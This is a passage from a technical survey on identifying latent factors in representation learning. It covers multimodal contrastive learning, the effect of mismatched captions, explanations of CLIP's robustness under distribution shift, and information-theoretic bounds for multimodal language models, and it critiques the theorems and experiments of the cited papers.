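The experiments of Simon and colleagues are better evidence that a preference for orthogonality is useful in training. They trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to the true factors. The data came from orthogonal mixing functions, so the experiment could not test what happens when the orthogonality assumption fails.

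A second test used two standard collections of synthetic images. An ordinary VAE indirectly favours orthogonal effects because, for each image, it represents the uncertainty in each factor separately. Using a more flexible representation of uncertainty removed this preference. A common measure of how well factors are separated, with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one collection and from 0.53 to 0.18 on the other, although the ordinary VAE's results varied widely between random seeds.

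### Which assumptions can be checked

No test on the observations alone can confirm that the true factors are independent, because Darmois's construction finds independent factors in any data with a smooth density. Orthogonality is equally hard to check, because it concerns the derivatives of an unknown mixing function with respect to unknown factors. It also depends on how the observation is measured, since doubling the red channel's values changes the angles between the effects of the factors. A mixing function that is orthogonal for one camera may therefore not be for another. Simon and colleagues regard orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor and do not propose verifying it in a dataset.

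Data can contradict the assumptions about segments. With ten factors and 30 segments, the 29 log-density ratios in the theorem must all be combinations of the same ten functions and a constant. If they are not, the model is wrong. With only 11 segments, there are just ten ratios, and this test cannot detect a violation. One can also check whether the recovered factors are independent within each segment. Passing these tests does not prove that the mixing function stayed the same.

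The best evidence about interventions comes from the design of the experiment. A programmer who renders images knows which variable the program changed, and a biologist knows which gene an experiment was meant to switch off, though not always what else it affected. Photographs from the internet come with no such record. It is also clear whether a rendered dataset contains all combinations of factor values, but checking this in real images requires knowing the factors first.

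The mixing function is often clearly not invertible. If one object hides another, for example, the image does not determine the hidden object's position. Text raises a more basic problem because words are discrete, and a mixing function whose output jumps from one word to the next has no Jacobian. Khemakhem and colleagues note that discrete observations need their own identifiability theory. One could apply the theorems to the continuous vectors with which a language model represents text, but the factors would then explain those vectors, and one would need separate evidence of how they relate to the text's meaning.

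### What high dimension changes

Additional observed dimensions can make factors easier to identify when the number of factors stays the same. Nguyen and Fu use this in a theorem that requires neither independent factors nor labels. Their condition is that the pixels' gradients with respect to the $d$ factors point in sufficiently different directions at every value of the factors. Each factor must have a dominant positive effect on some pixel and a dominant negative effect on another.

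The condition requires at least $2d$ observed features, or 20 for ten factors, and in this minimal case each feature responds to only one factor. An image with 27,648 values has far more room for diverse effects, and most of its pixels may respond to several factors. Nguyen and Fu support this with a limiting argument in which the derivatives are random and the number of features grows without bound. Their argument makes the condition more plausible for an image of a given size but does not guarantee it.

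High dimension also makes the restrictions on mixing functions less severe. Liouville's theorem allows few conformal maps from ten dimensions to ten, but many exist from ten dimensions into the space of images, and the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues covers these too. Two random directions in 27,648 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.006, so unrelated effects are often nearly orthogonal. But real effects can be related. A stronger lamp and a longer exposure brighten much the same pixels, and increasing the resolution does not separate them. Approximate versions of the assumptions also need their own theorems, such as the one in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) for mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances.

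Estimation becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. The theorems on segments and interventions use ratios between densities of whole images, which are hard to estimate for the same reasons that make reweighting impractical. Orthogonality requires controlling a Jacobian with one row per pixel and one column per factor, and Simon and colleagues describe doing this efficiently in high dimension as an open problem. More latent factors also require more segments or environments. A scene with 100 factors needs at least 101 segments in the theorem for time series, or 200 environments in the design with paired interventions, however many pixels each image has.

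## Recovering shared and private factors from several modalities

Where images alone leave the factors behind them undetermined, a second observation of the same scene can supply a further constraint. Take a photograph $x_1$ and its caption $x_2$. The object and its colour influence both, the background influences only the photograph, and the phrasing influences only the caption:

$$x_1=f_1(\text{object},\text{colour},\text{background}),\qquad x_2=f_2(\text{object},\text{colour},\text{phrasing}).$$

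Object and colour are the shared factors, and background and phrasing are the private ones. Each modality has its own mixing function, so a photograph and a sentence need not resemble each other.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that pairs of this kind determine the shared factors as a block. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend the result to any number of observations, or views, each with its own subset of the factors. The main assumptions are that

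- each mixing function is smooth and invertible, so the photograph alone determines object, colour and background, and the caption alone determines object, colour and phrasing;
- the shared factors have exactly the same values in both members of a pair;
- all factors are continuous and have a joint density that is positive almost everywhere, so any background can occur with any caption.

The shared factors may depend on each other, as they do if most bananas are yellow.

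### How pairs single out the shared factors

Contrastive learning trains one encoder per modality, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Matching pairs should receive similar codes, and photographs and captions from different pairs should receive dissimilar ones. CLIP, a widely used image–text model, learned in this way. With unlimited data and suitable settings, the training loss behaves like

$$\mathbb E\,\|g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\|-\tfrac12\big[H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big],$$

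where $H$ is the differential entropy, a measure of how widely the codes spread. Each code is a point in a unit cube with one dimension per shared factor. The largest possible entropy in this cube is 0, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. The proof then has three steps.

1. The smallest possible loss is zero. The distance is never negative and the entropy never positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. Encoders reach zero if they invert the mixing functions, keep only object and colour, and transform these two to a uniform distribution, for example with Darmois's construction. Every optimal pair of encoders must therefore match exactly and spread its codes uniformly.
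2. Private factors drop out. Change the background of a scene and nothing else. The caption stays the same, so its code does too, and the photograph's code has to match it. The photograph's code is therefore a function $h$ of object and colour alone. The same argument removes the phrasing from the caption's code.
3. No shared information is lost. If $h$ ignored some combination of object and colour, the codes would fill only a thin slice of the cube. If $h$ folded the space of factors over, the density of the codes would be infinite along the fold. A uniform distribution rules out both, so $h$ is invertible near every point, and the full proof extends this to the whole space.

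Object and colour stay mixed inside the block. Applying the 45-degree construction from the single-image case to the output of both encoders leaves matching codes matched, the distribution uniform and the loss at zero. We therefore cannot tell from any number of pairs whether a coordinate represents the object, the colour or a mixture. If object and colour depend on each other, the coordinates of an optimal code cannot correspond to them one to one, because the coordinates of a uniform distribution on the cube are independent.

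Recovering the background requires a further assumption. Yao and colleagues assume that it is independent of the shared factors. One can then look for a remainder that is independent of the shared code and, together with that code, determines the photograph. This works if the background is a single number. For any fixed object and colour, the remainder must either always rise or always fall as the background increases, and its distribution must be the same for every object and colour, so it can only be a rescaling of the background.

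Yao and colleagues state the result for blocks of any size, but independence alone is not enough to recover a block of two or more private factors. Suppose the background consists of two independent standard normal factors, and rotate this pair by an angle that depends on the object. The rotated pair is still statistically independent of object and colour, and a model that uses it can generate exactly the same photographs and captions, but the same background now has different rotated values for different objects.

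### Tests with known factors

In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues drew the factors from normal distributions and mixed them with random invertible networks. They measured $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that a regression can predict from the learned code. With independent factors, $R^2$ was at least 0.99 for the shared factors and 0 for the private ones. It was also 0 for factors that influence both modalities but take different values in each modality in some pairs.

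$R^2$ for the changeable factors rose to 0.87 when the shared factors caused them. This does not contradict the theorem, because a code that contains only the object still partly predicts its colour if, for example, most bananas are yellow. A high $R^2$ therefore does not show that the code contains the colour itself.

The same researchers also rendered scenes with matching captions. The object's shape and position were shared, but its colour was only loosely shared because each caption took its colour names from one of three palettes at random. The codes contained shape and position unless they had fewer than three or four dimensions, and they mostly omitted the object's rotation, the spotlight and the background. However, a classifier using the caption's code could identify which of five phrasings the caption used with 48–80% accuracy, whereas guessing would give about 20% if all were equally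 common. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrasing being discrete, which the theorem does not allow.

### What a third view adds

Suppose each photograph also comes with a pencil sketch that shows the object and the background but no colour. The photograph and caption determine a block containing the object and colour, and the photograph and sketch determine a block containing the object and background. Yao and colleagues prove that the data also determine what the two blocks share, which is the object alone. One can treat the blocks as a new pair of views and align them in the same way. The background is no longer private to the photograph, and it can also be separated from the object if the two are independent.

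Each additional view constrains the others, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten views have 1,013 subsets of two or more, and each subset may share a different block of factors. Yao and colleagues train one encoder per view rather than separate encoders for every subset, and use switches to select which coordinates to align for each subset. The coordinates of a uniform code would have to be independent, so their theorem requires uniformity only after a further transformation of the code. The theorem applies to a solution whose switches keep the most coordinates among those with the lowest loss. The learner must know how many factors each view has, but not how many any two views share.

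Finding that solution is a difficult optimisation problem, and in the main image–text experiment the learner received the true sharing pattern. A single training run on two images and a caption then reproduced the results of earlier methods that handle only two views. Yao and colleagues also tested how well the method separates individual factors, using pairs of images that differed in a few of them. It scored 0.42 and 0.30 out of 1 on two datasets, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier autoencoder-based method, so the separation was better but far from complete.

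### Separating individual factors through sparse links

Biomedical researchers often want to recover individual factors, and their modalities may not share any directly. For example, the outline of the heart on an X-ray can be related to the electrical activity in an ECG even if neither recording contains the other's factors. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multi-Modal Biomedical Observations*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) give each modality its own factors and allow causal links between them.

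The first theorem shows that all the linked factors of a modality can be recovered as a block, separate from its private noise. It requires that the mixing is smooth and invertible, and that every small change in these factors affects the observations in other modalities. The second condition is weaker than requiring another modality to determine the factors completely.

The second theorem separates the factors within each block if links between modalities are sparse. Let $G_{mn}$ be the matrix of derivatives that describe how the factors of modality $m$ depend on those of modality $n$, and let $\|\cdot\|_0$ count the non-zero entries. The condition is

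$$\sum_{m\neq n}\big\|T_m^{-1}G_{mn}T_n\big\|_0>\sum_{m\neq n}\|G_{mn}\|_0$$

for all invertible matrices $T_1,\dots,T_M$, one per modality, unless every one of them only reorders and rescales factors. In other words, any mixing of factors within a modality must create additional links between modalities. A learner that fits the data with no more links than the true model has then found the true factors, up to order and rescaling.

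Sun and colleagues illustrate this with three modalities and two separate causal chains. Each chain runs through one factor per modality, so the true model has four links. If one estimated factor in the middle modality mixes the two true ones, the model has six links, because the mixed factor also depends on the other chain's starting factor and one of the final factors depends on both middle factors. The condition fails if two factors of a modality are linked to exactly the same factors elsewhere, because mixing them then adds no link.

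When several modalities share factors directly, Sun and colleagues suggest recovering these factors as a block by contrastive learning and treating the block as a separate modality. In the running example, this would meet the sparsity condition if the object influenced only the background and the colour influenced only the phrasing.

In simulations, recovery was better when the links were sparser. In a test with images of digits and clothing, where the digit's position influenced the garment's, the average correlation between true and estimated factors was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and 0.63 for contrastive learning. In sleep recordings and retinal images, whose true factors are unknown, the method linked a sleep factor to blood oxygen and retinal factors to age, as medical research would suggest. But a mixture of several retinal factors would probably also be related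 to age, so this is weak evidence that the method separated them.

### Partly shared factors

Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, prove in one theorem that both shared and private factors can be recovered component-wise. They build on the sparsity condition of Sun and colleagues and add restrictions on the causal structure. Shared factors may cause private ones but not the reverse, and the private factors of modalities that share factors must be independent given the shared factors.

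A further condition requires that each modality has another with which it shares no factor, and that no third modality shares factors with both. A photograph and its caption cannot meet this condition alone, because they share the object. They would need at least one more modality, such as a temperature record, that shares no factor with either and is connected to them only through causal links. Benhamza and colleagues describe the condition as ruling out factors common to all modalities, but it is stricter, because it also fails for a chain of three in which the first and third modalities each share a different factor with the second.

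To find which factors are shared, the method matches the estimated factors of different modalities to minimise the total distance between matched factors. The table compares its results with those of the best other method tested.

| Data | $R^2$, new method | $R^2$, best other | Correlation, new method | Correlation, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 modalities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
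| Simulation, 3 modalities | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Simulation, 4 modalities | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Rendered images and text | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Simulated gene activity | – | – | 0.98 | 0.97 |

$R^2$ measures how much information the estimates contain about the true factors, even if each estimate mixes several of them. The correlation compares factors one by one, so it is closer to what the theorem claims. On that measure, the new method leads only on the gene data, by 0.01. The theorem does not cover the image–text test, because the images and the text all show or describe the same object. The experiments therefore show that the method works about as well as others, but they do little to confirm component-wise recovery.

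### Modalities that never occur all together

All these theorems assume that every modality is available for the same scene. In practice, captioned photographs are plentiful, and robots with touch sensors produce photographs paired with touch readings, but few datasets contain all three modalities. In *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask what can be identified from such separate collections of pairs.

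Their theorem considers one target modality, say the photograph, and the modalities $j$ that occur in pairs with it. Let $A_j$ be the Jacobian of modality $j$ with respect to the factors that the photograph shares with any other modality. Besides smooth invertible mixing, the theorem requires matrices $L_j$ such that

$$\sum_j L_jA_j=I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This means that no small change in the shared factors leaves all the paired modalities unchanged. The pairs then determine the shared factors as a block.

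Suppose the photograph shares object, colour and roughness with other modalities. The caption depends on object and colour, and the touch reading depends on object and roughness, so neither kind of pair covers all three factors alone, but the two together do. Now suppose the caption and the touch reading also both depend on warmth, which the photograph does not show. If the data contain only photograph–caption and photograph–touch pairs, they cannot show that the caption and the touch reading share this factor. A connected chain of pairs is therefore not enough to recover every shared factor.

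Li and colleagues tested the idea by adding three-dimensional shapes and touch to Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal language model, without changing the model's own parameters. They trained on pairs of text and shapes, text and touch, and images and touch. Their method named objects from 40 categories with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for a simpler adapter on the same model, but it had 78 million trainable parameters and the adapter only 9.5 million. Accuracy fell to 54.7% without the contrastive loss, so aligning the pairs helped. But these tests measure task performance, not whether the codes contain the right factors.

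### Captions that omit or misstate something

Real captions rarely match their photographs exactly. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, cite a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions. They start from a set $\mathcal I$ of meaningful factors that all influence the image, and distinguish two kinds of mismatch.

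- Selection bias: the caption expresses only a subset $\mathcal I_\theta$ of the factors and omits the rest.
- Perturbation bias: for a smaller subset $\mathcal I_\rho$ of the expressed factors, the caption sometimes gives a wrong value.

In their example, the photograph shows a large black cat, but the caption describes the cat as red and doesn't mention its size.

By the theorem, contrastive learning recovers, as a block, exactly the factors in $\mathcal I_\theta\setminus\mathcal I_\rho$, those that captions always express and never misstate. The size is not recovered because, like the background, it can change without affecting the caption. The colour is not recovered because a code that contained it would not always match between image and caption. Unlike Daunhawer and colleagues, Cai and colleagues allow any causal structure among the meaningful factors, but they still require continuous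 factors and a code with the right number of dimensions.

Taken literally, the result implies that the code excludes colour entirely if even one caption in a thousand names the wrong colour. But a code that includes colour can have almost the same loss as one that excludes it. Suppose the code has one dimension and captions always name the object correctly. Encoding the object gives a loss of zero. Encoding the colour gives a loss of at most about 0.001, because the colours differ in one pair in a thousand and two points in the unit interval are at most 1 apart. With such a small difference, training may not find the better solution.

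The experiments did not test such rare errors. In simulations with ten meaningful factors, Cai and colleagues perturbed the affected ones with probability 0.75. When the factors were independent, $R^2$ was close to 1 for those that should survive under the theorem and close to 0 for the others. In a test on real photographs of objects in a laboratory, the captions gave wrong values for the perturbed factors 90% of the time. A measure of agreement between predicted and true values was at least 0.8 for the surviving factors and 0 for the rest. In rendered scenes with causally related factors, a colour omitted from the captions became partly predictable once they included the object's position, which influenced the colour.

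The theorem also assumes that every caption omits the same factors. Ordinary captions mention colour only some of the time, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

Losing a factor can be harmful or useful, depending on the intended use. A general-purpose model needs detailed captions, because more data cannot recover a factor that every caption omits. An engineer who expects colour to shift could deliberately remove it from the captions, and the theorem then guarantees that an optimal code ignores it.

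### Where photographs and text break the assumptions

A photograph consists of far more numbers than its caption has words, but this difference alone does not affect the proof. Daunhawer and colleagues allow observations to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and each encoder reduces its modality to a code of the same size. Noise is also harmless if it can count as another private factor, which requires that the photograph still determines the object and the colour. In a very dark photograph, noise may hide the colour, so the same image is compatible with several captions. This violates the assumption of invertible mixing. The encoders cannot match exactly and still contain the colour, so the minimum of the loss is no longer zero and the proof no longer applies.

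Words are discrete, which conflicts with the assumption that factors are continuous. Because "red" covers a range of hues, a photograph's code could match the caption's exactly only if it stayed constant across all reds and jumped where orange begins, which no continuous encoder can do. Codes based only on discrete factors also cannot be uniform, and their differential entropy is minus infinity. An encoder can make the entropy finite by using a private factor, such as the background, to spread the codes slightly, while matching only slightly worse. The optimal code therefore need not exclude private factors. The theorem's predictions can still hold in practice, as they did for the laboratory photographs of Cai and colleagues, which had only discrete factors.

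A trained model can encode a photograph that has no caption, because each modality has its own encoder. Missing captions matter during training if people caption only some kinds of photographs. The assumption of a positive density then fails for the whole collection, and the pairs determine the shared factors only for the kinds of scene that have captions. If no observations are paired, identifiability results need stronger assumptions. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a result, limited to linear mixing functions, that recovers the individual factors from unpaired data in which different factors are missing from different observations.

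The basic theorem sets the size of the code to the number of factors that two modalities share, which is usually unknown. If they share two factors, a three-dimensional code can fill the cube only by including something else, and a one-dimensional code must lose part of the shared information. Daunhawer and colleagues found that colour, which was only loosely shared, entered the code when there was room for it. The more elaborate methods require other numbers instead. Sun and colleagues assume that the number of factors in each modality is known, and the matching step of Benhamza and colleagues caps the number of shared factors at a preset value. Daunhawer and colleagues suggest estimating the code size by trying several and looking for the point at which larger codes bring little improvement, but this rule of thumb has no guarantee.

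## Robustness results for multimodal models

Recovering the shared factors of photographs and captions is not enough to limit a model's error on a new distribution. If most photographs of cows show grass and the captions mention it, grass is a shared factor, and a classifier can still rely on it to identify cows. Results about error therefore need further assumptions. Much of the interest in these results began with CLIP, an image–text model whose accuracy fell far less under distribution shift than that of earlier image classifiers.

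### What made CLIP robust

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images by contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", one per class, and chooses the class whose text is most similar. It is usually compared with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. On ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, most of those classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses 6.

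Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better under shift too, so they measured effective robustness,

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-b\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

The curve $b$ is fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, so $\rho$ measures how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy would predict. The shifted test sets were ImageNetV2 and sets containing sketches, artworks, and everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints.

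"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" examines five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

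To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained the same image network on these photographs, once with the captions and a contrastive loss and once with class labels and a classification loss. Training with captions gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and training with labels gave 48.7%, but both kinds of model lay on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift. Neither was nearly as robust as CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

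A second experiment kept a more varied set of images and removed most of the text. It used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. A network first learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same image. It then learned to classify from the 11% of images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
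|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Each model kept about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift. Changing the prompts in over a hundred ways raised effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses did. Contrastive training on ImageNet photographs without text gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to assemble a varied training set without consistent labels.

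One plausible reason is that a collection from the web probably includes sketches and odd viewpoints, so test images that are rare or absent in ImageNet may lie well inside CLIP's training distribution. But the experiments compared only a few distributions, and OpenAI's own training set was not available. The experiments therefore can't be used to predict which collection will help against which shift.

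### How captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the training images are not the whole explanation. They prove that the contrastive loss and detailed captions can also produce robustness in a simplified model, in which both encoders are linear and the loss is a linearised version of CLIP's. The similarity of an image $x$ and a caption $x'$ is then $x^\top Mx'$, where the matrix $M$ combines the two encoders, and the training loss is

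$$-\langle M,\widehat C\rangle+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|M\|^2.$$

$\widehat C$ is the cross-covariance of images and captions in the training data, $\langle M,\widehat C\rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\rho$ is now the weight of a penalty. The minimum is at $M=\widehat C/\rho$, so training weights each pair of features by how strongly the two vary together in matching images and captions.

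Consider cows, with label $y=1$, and camels, with label $y=-1$. An animal's appearance $z_c$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background $z_b$ is almost exactly 1 for grass and $-1$ for sand. It matches the animal with a probability $p$ close to 1 in the source and 1/2 in the target. If the captions describe both features in full, the cross-covariance of $z_c$ with itself is $1+\sigma^2$, and that of $z_c$ with $z_b$ is $2p-1$. The prompt for a class describes the average animal and no particular background, so the classifier predicts the sign of

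$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_c+(2p-1)\,z_b.$$

The term $\sigma^2$ comes from what Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. The loss pushes a photograph of one cow away from the caption of another cow, which rewards features that distinguish individual cows. Grass looks much the same everywhere, so the loss does little to strengthen features that represent it.

For $\sigma=1$ and $p$ near 1, the classifier correctly classifies 69% of target images with a misleading background and 81% of all target images. No classifier can exceed about 84%. Ordinary supervised learning relies more on the background, which is less variable. A theorem that Xue and colleagues take from earlier work limits its accuracy to 2/3 on all target images and 1/3 on those with a misleading background, if the inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are examples.

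The benefit depends on the model's parameters. If all cows looked much alike, with $\sigma=0.1$, the animal's appearance alone would almost always give the right answer, but the same formula gives an accuracy of only 54% when the background misleads. With $\sigma=1$ and background values of $\pm2$ instead of $\pm1$, accuracy on misleading backgrounds would fall to 16%.

Another mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, can overcome a strong spurious feature. For example, nearly all photographs labelled "tree" may show green leaves, but photographs of wolves sometimes have bare trees in the background. A caption that mentions those trees provides evidence that trees need not be green, which a classifier trained only on the label "wolf" would ignore.

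The model for this case has $2m$ classes in $m$ pairs. Each pair has a core feature of size 1, whose sign gives the class, and a spurious feature of size $\alpha$, whose sign agrees with the class in the source but is random in the target. Both features also occur in images of all other classes, with independent signs and their sizes multiplied by $\beta<1$. Up to a common factor, training gives the core feature the weight $A=1+(m-1)\beta^2$ and the spurious one the weight $\alpha$. The correct class then scores at least $A-\alpha^2$, and a class from another pair at most $\beta(A+\alpha^2)$, so every prediction is right if

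$$(1-\beta)A>(1+\beta)\alpha^2.$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, this requires at least 3,586 classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet. Supervised learning's target accuracy is at most 60% in the same example. These results assume noiseless inputs and a training set that contains every combination of features equally often, though Xue and colleagues say a large sample is enough.

With about twice as many classes, captions must mention at least half of the features that do not define the class. Below that threshold, target accuracy is at most 50%. If captions contain only the class name, neither mechanism improves robustness. This agrees with the misalignment theorem, under which a code loses any factor that the captions omit.

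### Captions or training data?

Xue and colleagues tested their account on MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned images, and measured accuracy on six shifted versions of ImageNet. They trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained encoders. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training, judged by how accuracy under shift related to accuracy on the training distribution. But contrastive training was less accurate on the training distribution, so the two methods were about equally accurate under shift. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness.

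Removing the contrast between members of the same class also reduced robustness in a separate experiment that trained the encoders from scratch, but it had no visible effect when the encoders were fixed. The clearest support for the theorem comes from handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds with artificial captions. As predicted, the captions had to describe the variation among digits, but describing the background shades made little difference.

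The two accounts are partly compatible. The theorem applies only when captions describe how members of a class differ, and the Flickr captions often do not. For example, one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The captioned ImageNet photographs may have been a poor test of how much detailed captions can improve robustness. The YFCC experiment is harder to reconcile with a large role for captions, because a model that used them only as a source of class names was about as robust as CLIP.

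For CLIP, the training-data explanation has stronger evidence, because that evidence comes from comparing whole training methods on the same images. The theorem shows that captions can add robustness under certain conditions, but not that they did so in CLIP. A more direct test would be to train on one large, varied set of images with captions that vary in detail.

### Codes that adapt to the number of shared factors

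The theorems on block recovery need the number of shared factors in advance. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, show that training can find this number by itself. They study the loss that CLIP uses. With $s$ for the similarity of two codes, its image half is

$$-\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_1,x_2)/\tau\big)}{\mathbb E_{x_2'}\exp\big(s(x_1,x_2')/\tau\big)}\right],$$

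where $x_2$ is the caption of image $x_1$ and $x_2'$ is a randomly chosen caption. The other half exchanges images and captions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity, and training adjusts it together with the encoders.

The theorem assumes that some pair of encoders produces exactly matching codes that keep as much shared information as possible. Every pair that minimises the loss then produces codes with the same intrinsic dimension as the shared information, even if the codes have room for more. As in block recovery, a code with a higher intrinsic dimension would have to include private factors, which the other modality cannot match, and one with a lower intrinsic dimension would lose shared information.

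The formal definition of intrinsic dimension needs a correction. It is the smallest number of coordinates from which an invertible map can produce the code, but the map only has to be measurable and need not be continuous. Such a map can combine two numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits, so under the literal definition every non-constant code has intrinsic dimension 1. Requiring continuous maps would restore the intended meaning, but the theorem allows any measurable function as an encoder.

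The experiments support the intended result and used neural networks, which are continuous. When two 20-dimensional modalities shared five factors, the estimated dimension of the codes levelled off near 5 as their permitted size increased. For RNA and protein measurements from bone-marrow cells, the estimated dimension stayed at 10 or below even when the code had 29 dimensions. The temperature approached zero in both cases.

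The theorem assumes unlimited data from a single distribution, so it gives no error bound under shift. A smaller code could relax the requirements of other guarantees. If a target shifts 20 independent normal coordinates by 0.3 standard deviations each, the second moment of the density ratio is 6.0, but for five of those coordinates it is only 1.6. Using a code with just those five helps if the label depends only on them. The smaller code does not remove spurious features that both modalities contain, such as grass that appears in the images and is mentioned in the captions. It also does not ensure that the encoders' outputs still match on images unlike those in the source.

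### An information bound for multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer free-form questions about images, so classification error does not describe their performance well. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, instead use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $X$ be a query made up of an image and a text, $Y$ the reference response and $\hat Y$ the model's response. The effective mutual information is

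$$\mathrm{EMI}=I(X;\hat Y)-I(X;Y).$$

The subtraction accounts for differences between subjects in how varied the responses are. A model's responses to medical questions may carry less information than its responses to general ones simply because medical answers use a narrower vocabulary.

The simpler of two theorems bounds the fall in this quantity from source to target:

$$\mathrm{EMI}_S-\mathrm{EMI}_T\le\widehat H\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(V_S,V_T)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(W_S,W_T)\big)+8\Delta^{1/4}.$$

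- The visual term $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(V_S,V_T)$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target images, and $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(W_S,W_T)$ is the same for the texts.
- $\widehat H$ is the largest value, over all queries, of the entropy of the target's reference response plus the entropy of the model's response.
- $\Delta$ limits how far the overall distribution of the model's responses is from that of the reference responses, summed over source and target.

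The last term alone can make the bound vacuous. For $\Delta=0.01$ it is 2.5, but the left-hand side cannot exceed 1.4 (with natural logarithms) if all responses are "yes" or "no".

The theorem also assumes that the distributions of images for a given text, texts for a given image, and responses for a given query stay the same, which leaves little room for shift. If the distribution of texts and the distribution of images for each text are both fixed, the overall distribution of images cannot change. A purely visual shift therefore violates the assumptions, although Oh and colleagues present it as a special case of the theorem. A purely textual shift violates them for the same reason.

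Such shifts need the general theorem, which adds terms for changes in the relation between images and texts and in the correct response to a given query. Estimating the change in correct responses requires reference responses from the target distribution, just as estimating the joint optimal error in the classical bound requires target labels.

A small fall in EMI also does not guarantee correct responses. A model that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has the same mutual information as a perfect one. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI is close to a smooth version of the win rate, the share of queries on which a judge prefers the model's response to the reference. But the proof requires the model's responses to follow nearly the same distribution as the reference responses. If the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 0.01, the theorem bounds the gap between EMI and the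 smooth win rate only at 2.5, and lowering that bound to 0.1 requires a divergence below $10^{-13}$.

The experiments tested the simpler formula on four LLaVA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The synthetic shifts combined blurred or frosted images with typing errors and replaced words. The natural shifts combined less familiar photographs with translations into six languages.

| Correlation | 34 synthetic shifts | 27 natural shifts |
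|---|---|---|
| EMI with win rate, by model (rank correlation) | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Fall in EMI with its bound, all models together | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The bound accounts for about 56% of the variance in the drop in EMI under synthetic shifts and 32% under natural ones. Oh and colleagues had to estimate both sides of the inequality with other statistical methods. The correlations suggest that the bound is useful for ranking shifts by severity, but they cannot confirm that it is a valid upper limit.

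### Invariance assumed in every environment

Two papers from 2026 claim guarantees that multimodal representations remain reliable in new environments. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (Mai and Han, 2026) proposes a method that splits each modality's features into an invariant part and a spurious part, and predicts from the invariant parts alone. A theorem in the paper states that such a predictor has a strictly lower worst-case risk than one that uses the raw features.

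The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the relation between the invariant parts and the label is the same in all possible environments, including unseen ones. A learner has to establish this from a few training environments, and results on invariant risk minimisation show how hard that is. The theorem also requires a bounded, Lipschitz loss and invariant parts that contain some information about the raw input.

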